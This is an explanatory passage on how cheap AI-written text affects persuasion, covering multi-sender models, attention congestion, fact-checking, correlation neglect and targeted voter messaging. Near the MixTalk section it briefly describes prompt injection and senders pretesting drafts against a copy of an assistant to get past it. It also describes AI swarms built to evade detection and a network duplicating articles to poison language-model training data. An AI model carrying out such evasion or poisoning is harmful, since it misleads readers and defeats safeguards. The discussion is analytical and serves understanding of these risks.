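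Sanesi and Vaccari show that with three or more sources, complete honesty can be an equilibrium even if every source is biased. The reader believes a report if at most one source disagrees with it, so a source that lies alone bears the cost of lying without changing what the reader believes. This works only if the sources act separately. Someone who runs most of the accounts in a comment thread can make them all agree on a falsehood, and AI makes it cheap to give each account its own writing style.

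### One sender against two in the laboratory

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested the theory on 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones, so the prior probability of red was 30%, as in the ballot example. The receiver earned money for guessing the color correctly. In one version, a single sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The other version added a second sender, who earned money whenever the receiver guessed blue.

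Senders chose between a perfect detector, a biased one and none. The first sender's biased detector reported all red balls correctly but 20% of blue balls as red. The second sender's made the opposite error, reporting 20% of red balls as blue. The second sender saw the first sender's detector and its result before choosing, and the receiver saw both senders' choices and results. In theory, a single sender should always use the biased detector, while a first sender who faces an opponent should always use the perfect one.

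| | One sender: predicted | Observed | Two senders: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sender uses the biased detector | 100% | 66% | 0% | 48% |
| First sender uses the perfect detector | 0% | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| Correct guesses by an ideal reader of the evidence | 86% | 87.9% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Correct guesses by the actual receivers | 86% | 86% | 100% | 93% |

Competition cut the receivers' error rate from 14% to 7%, but did not fully reveal the truth. About three-quarters of the gain in information came from the second sender's evidence, and the rest from the first sender's change in behavior. First senders used the biased detector significantly less often when they had an opponent. They also used the perfect detector more often, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

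First senders had little reason to be more honest, because they earned about as much from the biased detector as from the perfect one. The other players did not punish bias reliably. When a first sender's biased detector reported red, the second sender's best reply was the detector biased the opposite way, but second senders chose it only 56% of the time. When the two biased detectors disagreed, the receiver should have guessed blue, but 23% of receivers guessed red.

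Apart from the limit on which detectors senders could use, conditions in the experiment were nearly ideal for competition. Evidence was free, nobody could falsify it, and the receiver had at most two results to read, with the exact error rates on the screen. Real opposed campaigns rarely have any of these advantages. The students' results are therefore probably closer to the most an opponent can achieve than to what a voter should expect from two campaigns that use language models.

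### Competing AI advisers

The same reasoning applies when the senders are AI systems advising a user. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AI advisers, none of which has exactly the user's goals. If some weighted average of the advisers' goals is close to the user's, competition can give the user nearly the same results as one perfectly aligned adviser.

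The two sources in Sanesi and Vaccari's symmetric case meet this condition because their biases cancel out. Two campaigns that care only about winning don't meet it, because no average of "always approve" and "always reject" depends on whether the measure is beneficial. Checkable evidence can still make such campaigns reveal the truth, but the guarantee for AI advisers covers neither them nor advisers that all lean the same way. For example, a user who asks five assistants whether to buy an extended warranty gains little if all five earn a commission on it.

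## Scarce attention and costly checking

The results on competing senders assume a receiver who reads everything, which few people can do. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours just to skim one month's published research relevant to general practice. A doctor with five hours will see less than 1% of it. What such a reader learns depends on how many useless messages surround the useful ones, and on whether senders have a reason to make their messages worth reading.

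### Crowding

Suppose a voter has time to read five messages about a ballot measure and picks them at random from a pool. If the pool contains ten messages, all informative, the voter reads five informative messages. Now suppose someone adds 90 messages that contain nothing false but nothing useful either. The voter will then read an average of 5 × 10/100 = 0.5 informative messages, with a 58% chance of reading none. To find five, the voter would have to read about 46 messages on average.

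The empty messages in this example harm the voter without anyone deceiving them. Even a voter who recognizes each message as empty after reading it has already lost the time it took to read. The uncontrolled messages discussed earlier, by contrast, did harm because readers could not tell them from controlled ones.

Senders crowd a channel because each one ignores how its message affects everyone else's chance of being read. Crowding is limited because senders will not keep spending more than a reader's attention is worth to them. If one reader's attention is worth $1 a day to all senders together, they can afford about two messages a day at $0.44 each, Musser's estimate for a human-written post. At $0.00002 each, they can afford 50,000. Delivery costs reduce that number, but where delivery is free, the limit is far above what anyone could read.

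### Why senders might welcome a charge

In *Information Congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2008) model a channel in which readers decide how many messages to open and senders decide whether to write. Suppose 1,000 senders could each write to the same reader. The value of being read falls evenly from $10 for the first sender to almost nothing for the last, and the value of their messages to the reader falls in the same order, from $1 to almost nothing. The reader opens messages at random and gets tired, so the cost of reading a message rises from almost nothing for the first one opened to $1 for the 200th. The reader stops when the next message would cost more to read than the average message is worth.

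In the table, sending really costs $0.01, and anything above that is a charge.

| Price of sending | Messages sent | Messages read | Reader's net benefit | Senders' net gain | Senders' net gain if they get the charge back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 990 | 101 | $25 | $500 | $500 |
| $1 | 586 | 141 | $50 | $414 | $994 |
| $3 | 354 | 165 | $68 | $292 | $1,351 |
| $7 | 204 | 180 | $81 | $183 | $1,610 |

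A higher price drives out the senders with the least to gain. The average message improves, so the reader opens more messages even though fewer arrive. In this example, senders gain as a group only if the money comes back to them, perhaps as lower fees for something else. At a price of about $8, the reader opens everything. Any further increase keeps out messages that both sender and reader want, and Anderson and de Palma show that a small subsidy would then do more good than a charge.

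Senders can gain from a charge even without a refund if different senders suit different readers. Van Zandt (2004) studies this case in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*. Suppose a bakery and a bookshop can each write to two people, and each person reads only one message, picked at random. A message is worth $10 to the shop if its own kind of customer reads it and $1 if the other person does. When sending is free, both shops write to both people, and each shop expects to make $5.50. With a charge of $0.60 per message, writing to the wrong person no longer pays, because a 50% chance of $1 is worth only $0.50. Each shop then writes only to its own customer, who is certain to read the message, and keeps $9.40 after the charge. The charge moves the work of screening from readers, who have to open a message to judge it, to senders, who already know what it contains.

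But a charge selects messages by how much the sender gains from being read, which may have little to do with how useful the messages are. A charge of a few cents would not deter a fraudster who makes thousands of dollars from each victim, though it might deter a neighborhood group. If the most profitable messages are the least useful, a charge makes the average message worse, and readers open fewer. Anderson and de Palma mention a proposal that avoids some of this problem, in which the sender pays a deposit and gets it back only if the reader likes the message.

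Actual prices have often encouraged crowding. In 2008 the US Post Office charged as little as 13 cents for a piece of bulk mail and 42 cents for an ordinary letter, although Americans threw away 46% of bulk mail unopened. *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (Anderson and de Palma, 2012) presents a later model of advertising, in which the total volume reaches an upper limit as more industries become able to advertise but is still too high.

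### Making a message worth reading

A sender who wants readers has to offer them something. A rationally inattentive reader, as economists use the term, weighs the benefit of information against the effort of taking it in, and sometimes chooses to stay partly ignorant.

Suppose that approving a beneficial measure is worth 1 to the ballot voter, approving a harmful one −1, and rejecting either 0. The campaign's best study passed every beneficial measure and 43% of harmful ones, which left the voter no better off than with no study. If reading the study takes any effort, this voter won't read it, and approval falls from 60% to zero. To win the voter back, the campaign must make the study more accurate. If the study passes a share q of harmful measures, reading it is worth 0.3 − 0.7q to the voter, and this must at least equal the effort of reading, measured on the same scale.

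| Cost of reading | Harmful measures the study passes | Measures approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Above 0.3 | Nobody reads it | 0% | 70% |

The campaign reveals more as the study gets harder to read, until even a perfectly accurate study isn't worth reading. The voter makes better decisions but is no better off, because the effort of reading offsets the whole benefit. An AI summary that makes the study easier to read could therefore lead the campaign to commission a vaguer one.

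Real campaigns face many readers and don't know how busy or demanding each one is. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, models this situation for measures whose value varies on a scale instead of being simply good or bad. Readers choose how much effort to make, and more effort gives them a better chance of taking the message in. Under fairly general assumptions, an optimal policy for the sender is to report values below a cutoff exactly and group all values above it together. A campaign might publish the exact benefit of a weak measure but describe every measure above the cutoff only as "good." Dall'Ara finds that the cutoff is higher when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, so the sender reveals more. A sender who also profits from attention itself, such as a state broadcaster that sells advertising, may do better by splitting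 the vague category in two, which gives more people a reason to tune in.

### Two senders and a busy reader

Jain and Whitmeyer add a rival company, so the buyer has to choose between two products that are equally likely to be good. Each company decides how much evidence to offer about its own product, and the buyer decides how much of it to take in. The effort of learning is k times the squared distance between the buyer's new belief and the prior, so firm conclusions take more effort than tentative ones.

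If each product has a 30% chance of being good, both companies can offer full evidence in equilibrium when k is at least 0.83, but not when it is lower. At k = 1, the buyer studies one product until their belief that it is good rises to 55% or falls to 5%. At 55% they buy it, and at 5% they buy the other one without studying it. The company whose product they study gains nothing by withholding some evidence, because the buyer could study the other product instead and choose just as well.

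When attention is free, a company can gain by blurring its bad news. If the evidence proves that the first product is bad, the buyer switches to the second immediately. If it leaves even a tiny chance that the first product is good, the buyer examines the second, and comes back to the first if the second is certainly bad.

Competition can therefore produce more disclosure when readers are busy, but a busy reader uses little of it. At k = 5, the buyer's belief moves only to 25% or 35%, however much evidence the companies offer. It is also always an equilibrium for both companies to offer nothing, because a buyer who expects no evidence doesn't look for it and wouldn't notice if one company offered more.

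Anonymous messages in a crowded pool seem likely to end up in that equilibrium. When reading takes effort, informative senders benefit only if readers have some idea which messages are informative before opening them, and readers who pick at random have none. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, finds that competition can overload a decision-maker and leave them knowing less, and that a single sender may cause overload on purpose.

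### Posts that change the subject

The Chinese government appears to have used volume in this way. It has long employed people to pose as ordinary citizens on social media, and most journalists and scholars assumed that their job was to argue with the government's critics. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this assumption with emails that a blogger had leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails, from 2013 and 2014, contained 43,757 posts that government commentators had reported as completed work.

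Most of these posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, expressions of gratitude and tributes to revolutionary heroes, and almost none argued with anyone. Readers who thought they could spot government commentators were looking for the wrong kind of post. When King and colleagues examined posts by people whom other users had accused of working for the government, 65% taunted foreign countries or took sides in an argument.

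King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. The posts were closely coordinated in content and timing, and King and colleagues conclude that they were meant to draw attention away from events that might lead to protest.

This could work even on readers who don't trust the government. If the aim is to crowd out posts about a demonstration so that fewer people see them, a slogan doesn't have to persuade anyone. However, King and colleagues inferred that aim from the posts' content and timing, which don't show how many readers missed something as a result. At the wages Musser estimated for Russian operations, writing 448 million posts would cost about $197 million. A cheap language model could write them for about $9,000.

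### What a check is worth

Besides choosing whether to read a message, a receiver can pay to check whether it is true. Without a study, the ballot voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the measure is beneficial, rejects it and gets 0. With a perfect check, the voter would approve the measure only if it is beneficial, for an average payoff of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The voter would therefore pay up to 0.3 for the check.

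A check is worth most to an undecided voter. It is worth 0.5 to a voter at exactly 50%, but only 0.05 to one who is 95% sure either way. The campaign's best study leaves the voter at exactly 50% after a favorable result, which makes it as vulnerable to checking as a study can be.

If a check costs less than 0.5, the campaign has to make a favorable result convincing enough that the voter doesn't bother to check. At a belief of μ, approving without a check is worth 2μ − 1, and checking first is worth μ minus the cost of the check, so the voter approves without checking if μ is at least 1 minus that cost.

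| Cost of a perfect check | Belief after a favorable result | Harmful measures the study passes | Measures approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 18% | 43% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 33% | 97% |
| Almost 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 30% | Almost 100% |

The voter never checks in any of these rows, but benefits because the campaign knows they could. A fact-checking tool that few people use may therefore still help voters. If the campaign's messages are only cheap talk, the voter ignores them and checks whenever checking costs less than 0.3.

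A committed sender such as the campaign can thus offer less information when reading gets easier, because the voter needs less reward for paying attention. But it has to offer more when checking gets easier, because the voter then has an alternative to taking its word.

### Could cheaper checking make senders vaguer?

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, predict the opposite for a sender who addresses a large audience. In their model, the truth is either 0 or 1, and each person chooses a level of support between 0 and 1, trying to match it. Each person can pay to learn the truth, and the price varies from person to person. The sender wants average support to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b. They argue that when checking gets cheaper, more people check bold claims, so the sender makes its messages vaguer.

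Their formulas don't support this. If the audience believes with probability μ that the truth is 1, and a share λ of people check, the sender's expected loss is

b² + (1 − λ)² μ(1 − μ).

The second term disappears when the audience is certain, so a sender who can commit does best by revealing everything, whatever checking costs. Lukyanov and Safaryan also consider a sender who can withhold evidence after learning the facts but cannot falsify it. They call the effect of cheaper checking ambiguous when this sender can only publish evidence or stay silent. They get vaguer messages by letting the sender add an unverifiable label. But in both versions the sender always publishes good news, and it rarely fails to reach the public. Silence therefore almost always means bad news, whatever the label, which leaves hardly any room to be vague.

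A large audience does not reverse the prediction for the ballot campaign either. If voters' checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the campaign's best study still leaves their belief at 50% after a favorable result. If the costs are spread between 0 and 0.5, it leaves their belief at 71%, so the study becomes more informative.

Lukyanov and Safaryan's account of what a sender does after people have checked is more convincing. Suppose the news is bad, the audience's belief is 50%, and the sender wants average support of 0.3. People who check give no support, and the rest give 0.5. If 20% check, average support is 0.4 and the sender needs to do nothing. If 80% check, it falls to 0.1, and the sender has a reason to fake the missing 0.2 with bots or invented figures. If faking can't close the gap, the sender may turn to repression, such as arrests or shutting down a platform, but only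 when the gap is large, because repression has a high fixed cost. When the news is good, checking raises support and reduces the need for faking or repression.

### When AI reads and checks for the audience

A language model can read the whole pool for the voter. Suppose an assistant filters the 100 messages and passes on nine of the ten informative ones and, by mistake, nine of the 90 empty ones. If the voter reads five of those 18, an average of 2.5 will be informative, instead of 0.5 without the assistant. But if senders add another 900 empty messages and the assistant's error rate stays the same, it passes on 99 empty ones, and the average falls to 0.4. To keep the average at 2.5, the share of empty messages the assistant passes on has to fall as fast as their number grows.

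An assistant that checks claims has to decide which ones are worth checking. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested how well language models do this in a game called MixTalk. One model played a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller who knew either 12 or 24 facts. It wrote a message to a second model, which had to estimate all the facts, including any that the message left out. Half of the facts were checkable, but the receiver could check only a few, and each check had a cost. Each claim also had a cost for the sender, which faced a heavy penalty if a check exposed a lie.

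Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. The table gives the receivers' results, where payoff is accuracy minus the amount spent on checks, apart from rounding.

| Receiver | Accuracy, 12 facts | Spent on checks | Payoff | Accuracy, 24 facts | Spent on checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
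| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The receivers were almost equally accurate, and nearly all the difference in their payoffs came from how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini, the only one that doesn't reason before answering, came last because it paid for far more checks than the others and got no more information from them. GPT-5 mini rejected more claims than Gemini 3 Flash, including nearly twice as many true ones, but was no more accurate.

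Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, and vice versa. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the best senders and a poor receiver, and Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. But GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a general rule.

The theory's predictions about credibility were more accurate. Mahmud and colleagues replayed the games between Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and nobody could check them, Grok invented and exaggerated much more, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell. When GPT-5 mini automatically saw the true value of anything Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavorable ones instead, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy was highest.

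Receivers also improved with simple advice. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and capped its spending slightly above theirs. In the games with 24 facts, its checking costs fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6%. In the smaller games, its payoff rose by less than 1%.

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may check more efficiently. The game's rules matter more for judging how an assistant would protect a real reader. Each receiver dealt with one sender at a time, so there was no crowding, and it knew the sender's goals and how common each fact was. Mahmud and colleagues also excluded prompt injection, in which a message hides instructions to the model that reads it. An assistant that opens messages from strangers would face such attacks constantly. A sender can also test thousands of drafts on its own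 copy of a widely used assistant before sending one. A draft that gets past the assistant for one reader will probably get past it for many others.

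## Audiences that misjudge what they read

When messages become abundant, readers who understand how senders choose them may learn less, but senders cannot push those readers' beliefs in a chosen direction. Senders can manipulate readers who are wrong about where messages come from, what they leave out or how to interpret them. Text that is easy to produce makes some of these mistakes easier to exploit, so it matters whether readers learn to avoid them with experience.

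### One report counted three times

Suppose a favorable report on the ballot measure is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the measure is beneficial as if it is harmful. One report raises the voter's belief from 30% to 39%, which is too low for approval. The campaign then posts the same report from three accounts. A voter who takes the posts for three independent reports multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times,

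3/7 × 1.5³ ≈ 10.1/7,

which is a belief of 59%, and approves. The correct belief is still 39%, because the campaign would have posted the extra copies whether or not the measure was beneficial.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and it can happen without fake accounts. A voter might read the report and then hear from two friends that the measure looks good. If both friends relied on the same report and the voter treats their opinions as separate evidence, the voter again ends up at 59%. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In its model, a person's influence on the group's opinion depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. A sender who convinces one well-connected person therefore gets the message repeated to many others without writing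 more copies.

Repetition can make up for weak evidence. If a report is only 1.1 times as likely for a beneficial measure as for one that isn't, nine copies are enough to win the voter's approval. If it is 1.01 times as likely, it takes 86 copies. Writing 86 posts costs about $38 at the wages Musser estimated, and less than a fifth of a cent with a cheap model.

But repeating a message doesn't sway readers who consider it worthless, because each copy multiplies their odds by 1. Copies therefore help a campaign whose posts look like ordinary people's opinions, if readers give each opinion even a little weight, but not a campaign that posts cheap talk under its own name to readers who already discount it completely.

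### How copies raise the limit on persuasion

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, works out how far a sender can sway a receiver who knows how reliable each report is by itself but treats all the reports as independent. The sender commits to a rule for producing reports, as in Bayesian persuasion. The table applies the paper's formula to the ballot campaign, which publishes each result as several seemingly separate reports.

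| Copies of each result | Harmful measures with favorable reports | Measures approved | Correct belief after favorable reports | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 40% | 54% |
| 3 | 75% | 83% | 36% | 47% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 32% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 30% | 31% |

In every row, the voter's own belief after favorable reports is 50%, just enough to approve. Approval can now exceed the 60% limit because the voter misjudges what the reports mean. From the second row on, the voter decides less accurately than with no reports.

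A sender can even lead readers to believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the sender runs ten accounts. When the claim is true, all ten support it a third of the time. The rest of the time, four support it and six oppose it. When the claim is false, the sender swaps support and opposition. Each account is right 60% of the time, but two-thirds of the time the accounts favor the wrong side six to four. A reader who treats the accounts as independent then becomes 69% sure of the wrong answer.

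A reader who understood the scheme would always know the truth, because exactly four supporters would mean the claim is true and exactly six would mean it is false. Checking each account's record separately wouldn't expose the scheme, since every account is as reliable as it seems. Levy and colleagues prove that, with enough reports, the sender can produce almost any belief it wants almost every time.

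They describe their analysis as a worst case because the receiver ignores correlation completely and the sender can commit to a rule. Their companion paper, *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, shows that rival campaigns can still manipulate voters who neglect correlation, and that competition between targeted campaigns can increase polarization.

### Double counting in the laboratory

Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people double count when they know exactly how information reaches them. Participants at the University of Bonn, mostly students, estimated a hidden number from the noisy readings of four computers. In one round the number was 10 and the readings were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75.

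The control group saw four readings: 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the 12 and three reports, each of which averaged the 12 with one of the other readings: 10.5, 11 and 6. This group could recover each original reading by doubling the report and subtracting 12, so 10.5 gives 9. Someone who just averaged the four visible numbers would answer 9.88, because the 12 counts too heavily. The group's median answer was 9.2, compared with 7.95 in the control group.

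Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0 for the correct estimate to 1 for complete double counting. In the version they published in 2019, the median score over ten rounds was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for the control group. Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed it. Participants also double counted when they forecast German economic growth from two newspaper articles with overlapping information.

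People were much better at correcting for exaggeration than for repetition. When Enke and Zimmermann multiplied three of the four readings by 1.5 and told participants, the median participant corrected fully. So a reader may subtract a campaign's exaggeration, as the investors in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model do, and still count the same report three times.

Double counting did not fade with experience over the ten rounds, although participants in this version received no feedback between rounds. In a second experiment, Enke and Zimmermann tested whether double counting also affects market prices by having 288 people trade assets whose values depended on the same hidden numbers. After each round, the traders learned the true value and their own profit. Traders who double counted more earned less, but neither their beliefs nor market prices became more accurate over time.

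The feedback may have been hard to interpret because participants' errors had no consistent direction. They guessed too high when the repeated reading was too high and too low when it was too low. A campaign's copies always favor the campaign, so voters might notice the bias more easily if they regularly found out which measures were harmful.

Prompts worked much better than experience. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did to the readings lowered the median score to 0.09, and a simpler version of the task lowered it to zero. Apparently, most people can correct for repetition once they notice it.

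### Crowds of AI accounts

Identical wording is a hint that messages share a source. A language model can remove that hint by writing every copy differently, so AI may make double counting more common as well as easier to exploit.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI agents that would do this on a large scale. They define a swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate across platforms. Such a swarm could join several communities and make it look as if many unconnected people held the same opinion. Readers might then treat the apparent agreement as independent evidence and repeat the opinion. Varied writing and posting times would also make the accounts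 harder to detect, because detection generally relies on accounts behaving too much alike.

Some of the components already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs, and deepfakes from 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed at programs that collect training data for language models. If so, the sender is trying to get AI systems that people will later consult to double-count the duplicated articles.

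Claims about how swarms affect public opinion are still forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues describe harms that swarms could cause, but report no measurements of a swarm's effect on opinions or votes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines risks in Africa, likewise treats the infiltration of online communities as a plausible scenario. It predicts that campaigns will combine people and AI, because effective operations still depend on local networks.

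Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large influence campaign on Twitter in 2016 using human staff, and its results give some reason for doubt. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits human labor placed on such operations, including cost and the speed of testing new messages. But the 86 copies in the ballot example work only if the same voter sees all of them. Cheap writing alone would not achieve this, though swarms might by settling in small communities where members read most posts.

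### Readers who take claims literally

Some readers don't adjust for exaggeration. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender, such as a financial analyst, whose audience includes credulous investors, who take every claim literally, and sophisticated ones, who know how much to discount it.

Suppose the analyst wants investors, on average, to value a share at $5 more than it is worth. Sophisticated investors work out the true value, so the analyst can raise the average only by misleading the credulous ones. If 20% of investors are credulous, the analyst overstates the value by $25, because 20% of $25 is $5. If only 5% are credulous, the analyst overstates it by $100. In both cases the analyst gets the average they want, even though most investors know the true value.

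Learning may therefore not reduce the harm. When most credulous investors become sophisticated, each one who remains is misled by more, and the average error stays at $5. If an investor's loss rises with the square of the error, cutting the credulous share from 20% to 5% quadruples total losses. The result assumes that claims can grow without limit. A ceiling, such as a five-star maximum rating, limits how far the sender can mislead credulous readers, but it also gives sophisticated readers less information.

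Credulous readers also give the sender a reason to stay biased. If every investor were sophisticated, the analyst's bias would only make reports less informative, and the firm would gain by separating its research from its investment banking business. When some investors are credulous, the firm profits from the bias, so it may not separate the two unless a regulator requires it. Kartik and colleagues cite evidence that analysts' recommendations are too optimistic and deceive some investors.

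Unlike the analyst, the ballot campaign has no target it could overshoot, so it calls every measure beneficial if lying has no downside. Sophisticated voters ignore the campaign and judge 70% of measures correctly, while credulous voters approve everything and judge 30% correctly.

When messages cost less to write, senders can profit even if far fewer readers believe them. Suppose each person who believes a message is worth $100 to its sender, and delivery is free. If a message costs $0.44 to write, the sender breaks even when one reader in 227 believes it. If it costs $0.00002, one in five million is enough, so the messages could stay profitable even if almost everyone learned to ignore them. In practice, delivery also costs money, so a larger share of readers would have to believe the message, perhaps a much larger one.

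### Readers who trust silence

A sender can also mislead readers without making a false claim, by leaving out bad news. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the seller can prove the quality or say nothing. If buyers assume that silent sellers have an average quality of 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 will prove it. The average among the rest is then 2, so sellers with a 3 will prove theirs too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 prove theirs as well. In equilibrium, only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers treat silence as proof of the worst quality.

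*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in the laboratory. Senders mostly disclosed good information and withheld bad information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence, so senders profited from withholding. If buyers in the example still assume silence means a 3 when only sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent, they overestimate those products by 1.5 points on average.

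The evidence that people learn is stronger for trusting silence than for double counting. Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted silent senders too much without repeated feedback. In the 2015 version of their paper, they also reported that receivers judged silence more accurately after seeing how often senders of each quality had disclosed. One possible explanation is that a buyer who trusts silence always overestimates silent sellers and can correct this with a simple rule, while someone who double counts sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low.

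A website could publish disclosure rates for its sellers, but few voters have comparable figures for political campaigns. Readers also notice an omission more easily when there is one obvious fact to disclose. If a long, well-written report covers twenty facts, they may not notice that it leaves out the twenty-first, and AI makes such reports cheap to write.

### Explanations designed to fit the facts

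Even when everyone knows the same facts, senders can compete to explain them. In economists' models of this kind of persuasion, the sender proposes an explanation, and the receiver accepts it if it fits the known facts better than the alternatives, meaning that those facts would have been more likely if it were right. The receiver then updates their belief using the best-fitting explanation, without considering that the sender chose it after seeing the facts.

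Suppose six towns have adopted versions of the ballot measure. It failed in the first three and succeeded in the last three. The voter initially treats every town as equally good evidence, and expects a beneficial measure to succeed in 75% of towns and a harmful one in 25%. Three successes and three failures cancel out, so the voter's belief stays at 30%.

The campaign then argues that only the last three towns count, because the first three used an outdated design that fails 90% of the time even if the measure is beneficial. Its opponent argues that only the first three count, because the last three received state grants that make even harmful measures succeed 90% of the time.

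| Explanation | Probability of the known results | Voter's belief that the measure is beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| All six towns count | 0.7% | 30% |
| Only the last three count (campaign) | 10% | 92% |
| Only the first three count (opponent) | 22% | 2% |

A voter who hears only the campaign approves the measure. One who hears both sides accepts the opponent's explanation and becomes almost certain that the measure is harmful. If all six towns are equally good evidence, both sides are wrong, but voters will believe either side over an expert who says so. An honest explanation has to allow for chance, which makes any particular sequence of results unlikely, while an explanation written after the results are known can make them look much more predictable.

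Competition between explanations also tends to leave people's beliefs unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the facts under an explanation, multiplied by the voter's new belief, can't exceed the voter's prior belief. So an explanation that raises the belief from 30% to 50% can give the facts a probability of at most 60%. The same arithmetic limited approval to 60% in the Bayesian persuasion model. An explanation that makes the facts inevitable whether the measure is beneficial or harmful can give them a probability of 100%, but it leaves the belief at 30%.

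The opponent can use this to cancel strong evidence. Suppose the measure succeeded in all six towns. A voter who treats every town as equally good evidence would be 99.7% sure that the measure is beneficial. The opponent replies that all six towns received grants that guaranteed success. This explanation fits the results perfectly, so the voter goes back to being 30% sure and rejects the measure. Opposed senders revealed the whole truth when everyone agreed on what the evidence meant, but the voter may learn nothing if they can attach any explanation they like to it.

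*Causal Persuasion* (2026) models explanations about causes and reaches a similar conclusion about naive receivers. Suppose a factory's waste makes people nearby ill, but the company wants them to blame something else, such as an old pipe that both polluted the water and attracted the factory to the site. A sophisticated receiver would not accept this false explanation, but a naive one might, especially if they also hold an unrelated mistaken belief, such as that the waste killed the fish. The company can point out that mistake and offer a new explanation that fits all the data but leaves out the true link between the waste and the illness. The paper calls this "persuasion by nitpicking."

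Finding an explanation that fits the facts and favors the sender takes work, as does the search for persuasive facts in Wojtowicz's model. A language model can draft hundreds of explanations and keep the best one. In a conversation, it can also find out which facts a voter already knows and choose an explanation that fits them.

People could learn to distrust such explanations by testing them against new facts. If a seventh town adopts the measure with the new design and no grant, its result will help the voter judge both sides' explanations. But either side can change its explanation once the result is known, perhaps by blaming a bad winter. The test works better if both sides have to predict the result, for the same reason that medical journals require researchers to register trials before starting them.

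People may also not realize that they have anything to correct. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) compared people who received false stories with people who received false quantitative information. Those who received stories ended up further from the rational answer but were more confident in their beliefs. Further experiments suggested that the stories influenced even people who said they had not been influenced.

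## Targeted messages and majority rule

The ballot campaign has so far told every voter the same thing, so they all vote the same way, but it needs only a majority to pass a measure. A campaign that can show different things to different voters can get harmful measures passed more often, even if every voter understands exactly how it chooses what to show them.

### Three voters who see different reports

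Suppose three voters decide on the measure by majority. Each has the same 30% prior and 50% threshold as before, and votes on their own belief without thinking about the other two. With a single public study, 60% of measures still pass.

In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) solve an example that uses the same numbers, but the sender reports to each voter privately. When a measure is beneficial, all three voters get a favorable report. When it is harmful, two voters chosen at random get a favorable report 9/14 of the time, and the rest of the time none do. The voters know this rule, but each sees only their own report.

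Out of 100 measures, the 30 beneficial ones pass unanimously, and the campaign persuades two voters to approve 45 of the 70 harmful ones. Each voter is one of those two on 30 of the 45, and so receives favorable reports on 30 beneficial measures and 30 harmful ones. A measure with a favorable report therefore has a 50% chance of being beneficial from the voter's perspective, and the voter approves it. In total, 75 measures pass.

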